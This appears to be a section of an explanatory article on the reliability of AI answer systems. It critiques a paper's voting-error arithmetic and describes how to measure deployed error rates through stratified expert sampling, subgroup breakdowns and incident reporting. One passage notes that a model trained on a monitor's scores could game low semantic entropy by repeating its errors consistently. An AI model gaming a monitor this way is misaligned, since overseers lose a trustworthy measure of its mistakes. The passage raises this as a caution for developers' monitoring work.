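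The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation (ρ) of up to about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra error, because the formula for that limit gives 1 − ρ, the share of independence the system needs, instead of ρ. With 13 models, the correlation would have to stay below about 0.00005.

Adding models only after a disagreement creates a further problem. If at least four of the first five models give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without querying the others. The paper's formula assumes that wrong answers coincide. Under that assumption, even if the models err independently, the system would accept a wrong answer this way about 30 times per million, which alone is about nine times the six-sigma limit.

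Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share, which rules out any general guarantee. Voting may still be worthwhile, since 4,000 errors per million would be far better than the 50,000 from a single cheap model. They also cite an experiment by Naik in which precision on 78 cases rose from 73.1% with one model to 93.9% with two and 95.6% with three. The gain from the third model corresponds to about one case, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

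### What to measure in use

Tests before release can't show how many errors will reach users, because real questions differ from test questions and facts change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions reliance on outdated information as a problem that may appear only in real use. Developers should track what share of the answers that pass all the system's checks are wrong. They can estimate this by having experts mark a random sample of those answers.

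A developer who samples high-stakes answers more heavily has to correct the estimate for this. For example, if the system releases 1,000 answers, experts might mark half of the high-stakes ones and 5% of the rest.

| Answers | Released | Marked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 100 | 50 | 3 | 6 |
| Others | 900 | 45 | 9 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 12 | 186 |

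The estimated error rate is 18.6%. Dividing the 12 errors found by the 95 answers marked would give 12.6%, which is too low because the sample contains too many high-stakes answers. The estimate is uncertain because, with 9 errors among the 45 low-stakes answers, the true rate for that group could easily be anywhere between 11% and 34%.

Another model can help mark the answers, but people should mark some of the same ones to measure its mistakes, since a model that shares the system's errors will undercount them. Shared errors can also distort comparisons between two versions of a system. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

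Developers should run some of the sampled answers through every check, even after one check has flagged them. Otherwise they can see from the log what the source check found among answers that passed the uncertainty filter, but not whether it would also have caught the errors that the filter stopped. They need both figures to calculate how much the checks overlap and which check adds too little to be worth running.

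Error rates should also be broken down by group. Artsi and colleagues describe a study by Ji and colleagues in which models got more than 30% of medical questions wrong when the prompt mentioned low income or homelessness, which were irrelevant to the questions. The log should also record the share of questions the system answered, how many correct answers it withheld, and what users did after a flag or refusal, since warnings don't reliably lead people to check.

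According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, monitoring can become unreliable when developers train a system on the monitor's scores. If training rewarded low semantic entropy, for example, the model could earn the reward by repeating its errors more consistently. Human audits would still reveal this if developers never used the results for training.

Staff can classify each error in the sample by repeating the question, rewording it and looking up the answer. If most errors are confabulations, a stricter threshold may help. Consistent errors require better sources, and missing warnings require a better checklist.

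Severe errors need to be counted separately because they are rare. If experts check 300 released answers and find no severe errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. Reports from users and staff can reveal cases that a small sample misses. World Health Organization guidance, as summarised by Artsi and colleagues, calls for incident reporting alongside continuous monitoring, with a way to update or withdraw the model. Incident reports can't provide an error rate, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. For example, a parent who gave the wrong dose and saw no ill effect would have no reason to report it.
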